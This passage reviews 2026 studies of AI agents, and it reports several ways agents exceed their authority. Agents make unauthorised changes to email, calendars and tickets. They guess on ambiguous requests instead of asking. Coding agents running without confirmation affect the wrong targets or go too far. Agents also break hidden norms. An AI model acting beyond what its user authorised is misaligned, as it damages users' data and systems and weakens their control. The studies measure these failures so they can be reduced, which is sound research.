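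The 201 tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each comes with a list, hidden from the agent, of the changes that the request authorises. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also add an unauthorised comment to a linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs made at least one unlisted change. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models met most of the goals.

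The paper also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal. This figure overstates how often an agent completes a task but also makes changes it shouldn't. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question. Those tasks have no goal to check, so every run is counted as successful. In the other tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs made an unauthorised change.

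Ambiguity caused more trouble. When two emails matched the user's description, for example, models often picked one and forwarded it. They made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks, despite instructions to ask. Whether a model needs to ask is partly a matter of opinion. Three people who checked a sample agreed that a question was necessary in 10 of 13 tasks labelled ambiguous in the benchmark.

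Ji and colleagues studied coding agents that manage servers, code and data. They took 69 jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system. The agents ran without human confirmation. The table pools results from five combinations of model and software.

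| What varied in the request | Agents acted | Safe success when they acted |
|---|---|---|
| Target: clearest to vaguest | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% |
| Intended action: clearest to vaguest | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% |
| Possible damage: contained to widespread | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% |

With the vaguest targets, the agents usually guessed, and three quarters of their actions affected something the user hadn't meant. In the last row, the agents acted about as often when a mistake could do more damage as when it could do less. An agent that weighed expected losses would have acted less often in the riskier case. Only the wording of the request signalled the danger, and there were only two levels of it, so a more vivid warning might have had more effect.

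Overall, the agents affected the wrong target or went too far in 27 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. The abstract's higher figures, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, leave out runs in which the agent did nothing. Two of the models were their makers' smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38 to 45 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek-v4 did so in fewer than 2 per cent. The same small OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own coding tool as in another one. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's tool makes asking the user an explicit option.

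In these two tests, the agent could often avoid harm by asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) removed that option but let the agent discover the unstated requirement by looking. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated phone. For example, a user who wants to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose files from current projects or files without a backup, and the agent can check for both. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in scenarios about irreversible harm, at 50 per cent.

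These scores don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Many of the requirements also involve doing something, such as switching on a setting, rather than avoiding something. The pattern of failures is more informative. When the models met only some of the requirements, they had often acted on the information they already had without looking for anything that might change the answer.

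### Learning limits from other people's conduct

Background knowledge doesn't help with a rule peculiar to one place. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn such rules by watching. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place with at least five programmed characters. A hidden norm applies to everyone, and it might forbid one of the exits, set the shape of a queue or allow movement only on certain turns. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from its training.

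The newcomer can learn the norm by seeing the others comply, by seeing a red cross appear on anyone who breaks it, and by receiving a cross and a penalty when it breaks the norm itself. Constraint learners use the first kind of evidence.

Li and colleagues then tested the newcomers in new situations, where the shortest route to the goal always broke the norm. The best language model completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of episodes. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after their own penalties but learned little from the others' compliance or penalties, and further training did little to improve this. A household robot that learned in the same way would have to break a plate before learning to avoid it.

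The result probably doesn't mean that observation contains too little information. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian agents learned most of their norms from what others did, within a similar number of steps. But they started with a list of possible norms, whereas a language model has to generate the possible norms itself.

Evidence from real human work comes mainly from software, where a project keeps both its current code and a history of past changes. The current code is like the room that Shah and colleagues' robot finds itself in. *Learning to Commit* (2026) argues that the current code isn't enough, because it shows a project's final state but not the changes people made to reach it. An agent that built up skills from one project's history produced later changes that fitted the project's habits better. One measure was whether the agent edited plausible parts of the code, which is close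 to a test for side effects.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, turn past work into explicit rules before the agent starts. Their system, RepoNorm, reads a project's written guides and also looks for conventions in the code. To check a suspected convention, it goes through the following steps:

1. Find the pieces of code to which the convention should apply.
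2. Inspect all of them, or a sample, for support and counterexamples.
3. If there are counterexamples, narrow the convention once and check it again.
4. Consult the history of changes if a question remains.

In one project, several functions that reduce a list to a single value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. Two others, which add up or join the items, don't. The system therefore limits the convention to functions that pick one item from the list. It also doesn't count two of the supporting functions as independent evidence, because they share underlying code. Ten recordings of one friend's routine shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence either.

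He and colleagues tested three models on 121 coding tasks. With the extracted rules, compliance with norms not stated in the request rose by 11 to 18 per cent in relative terms. For example, a 15 per cent rise would take compliance from 60 to 69 per cent. The agents also passed somewhat more of the functional tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the improvement must come from the written guides. One agent's code passed all 171 functional checks but left out the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. An agent could learn that rule from the guide alone, and the reported gains don't separate such rules from conventions that can be learned only from the code. About 14 per cent of the extracted norms in a sample were wrong, so an agent that followed them all would follow some rules the project doesn't have.
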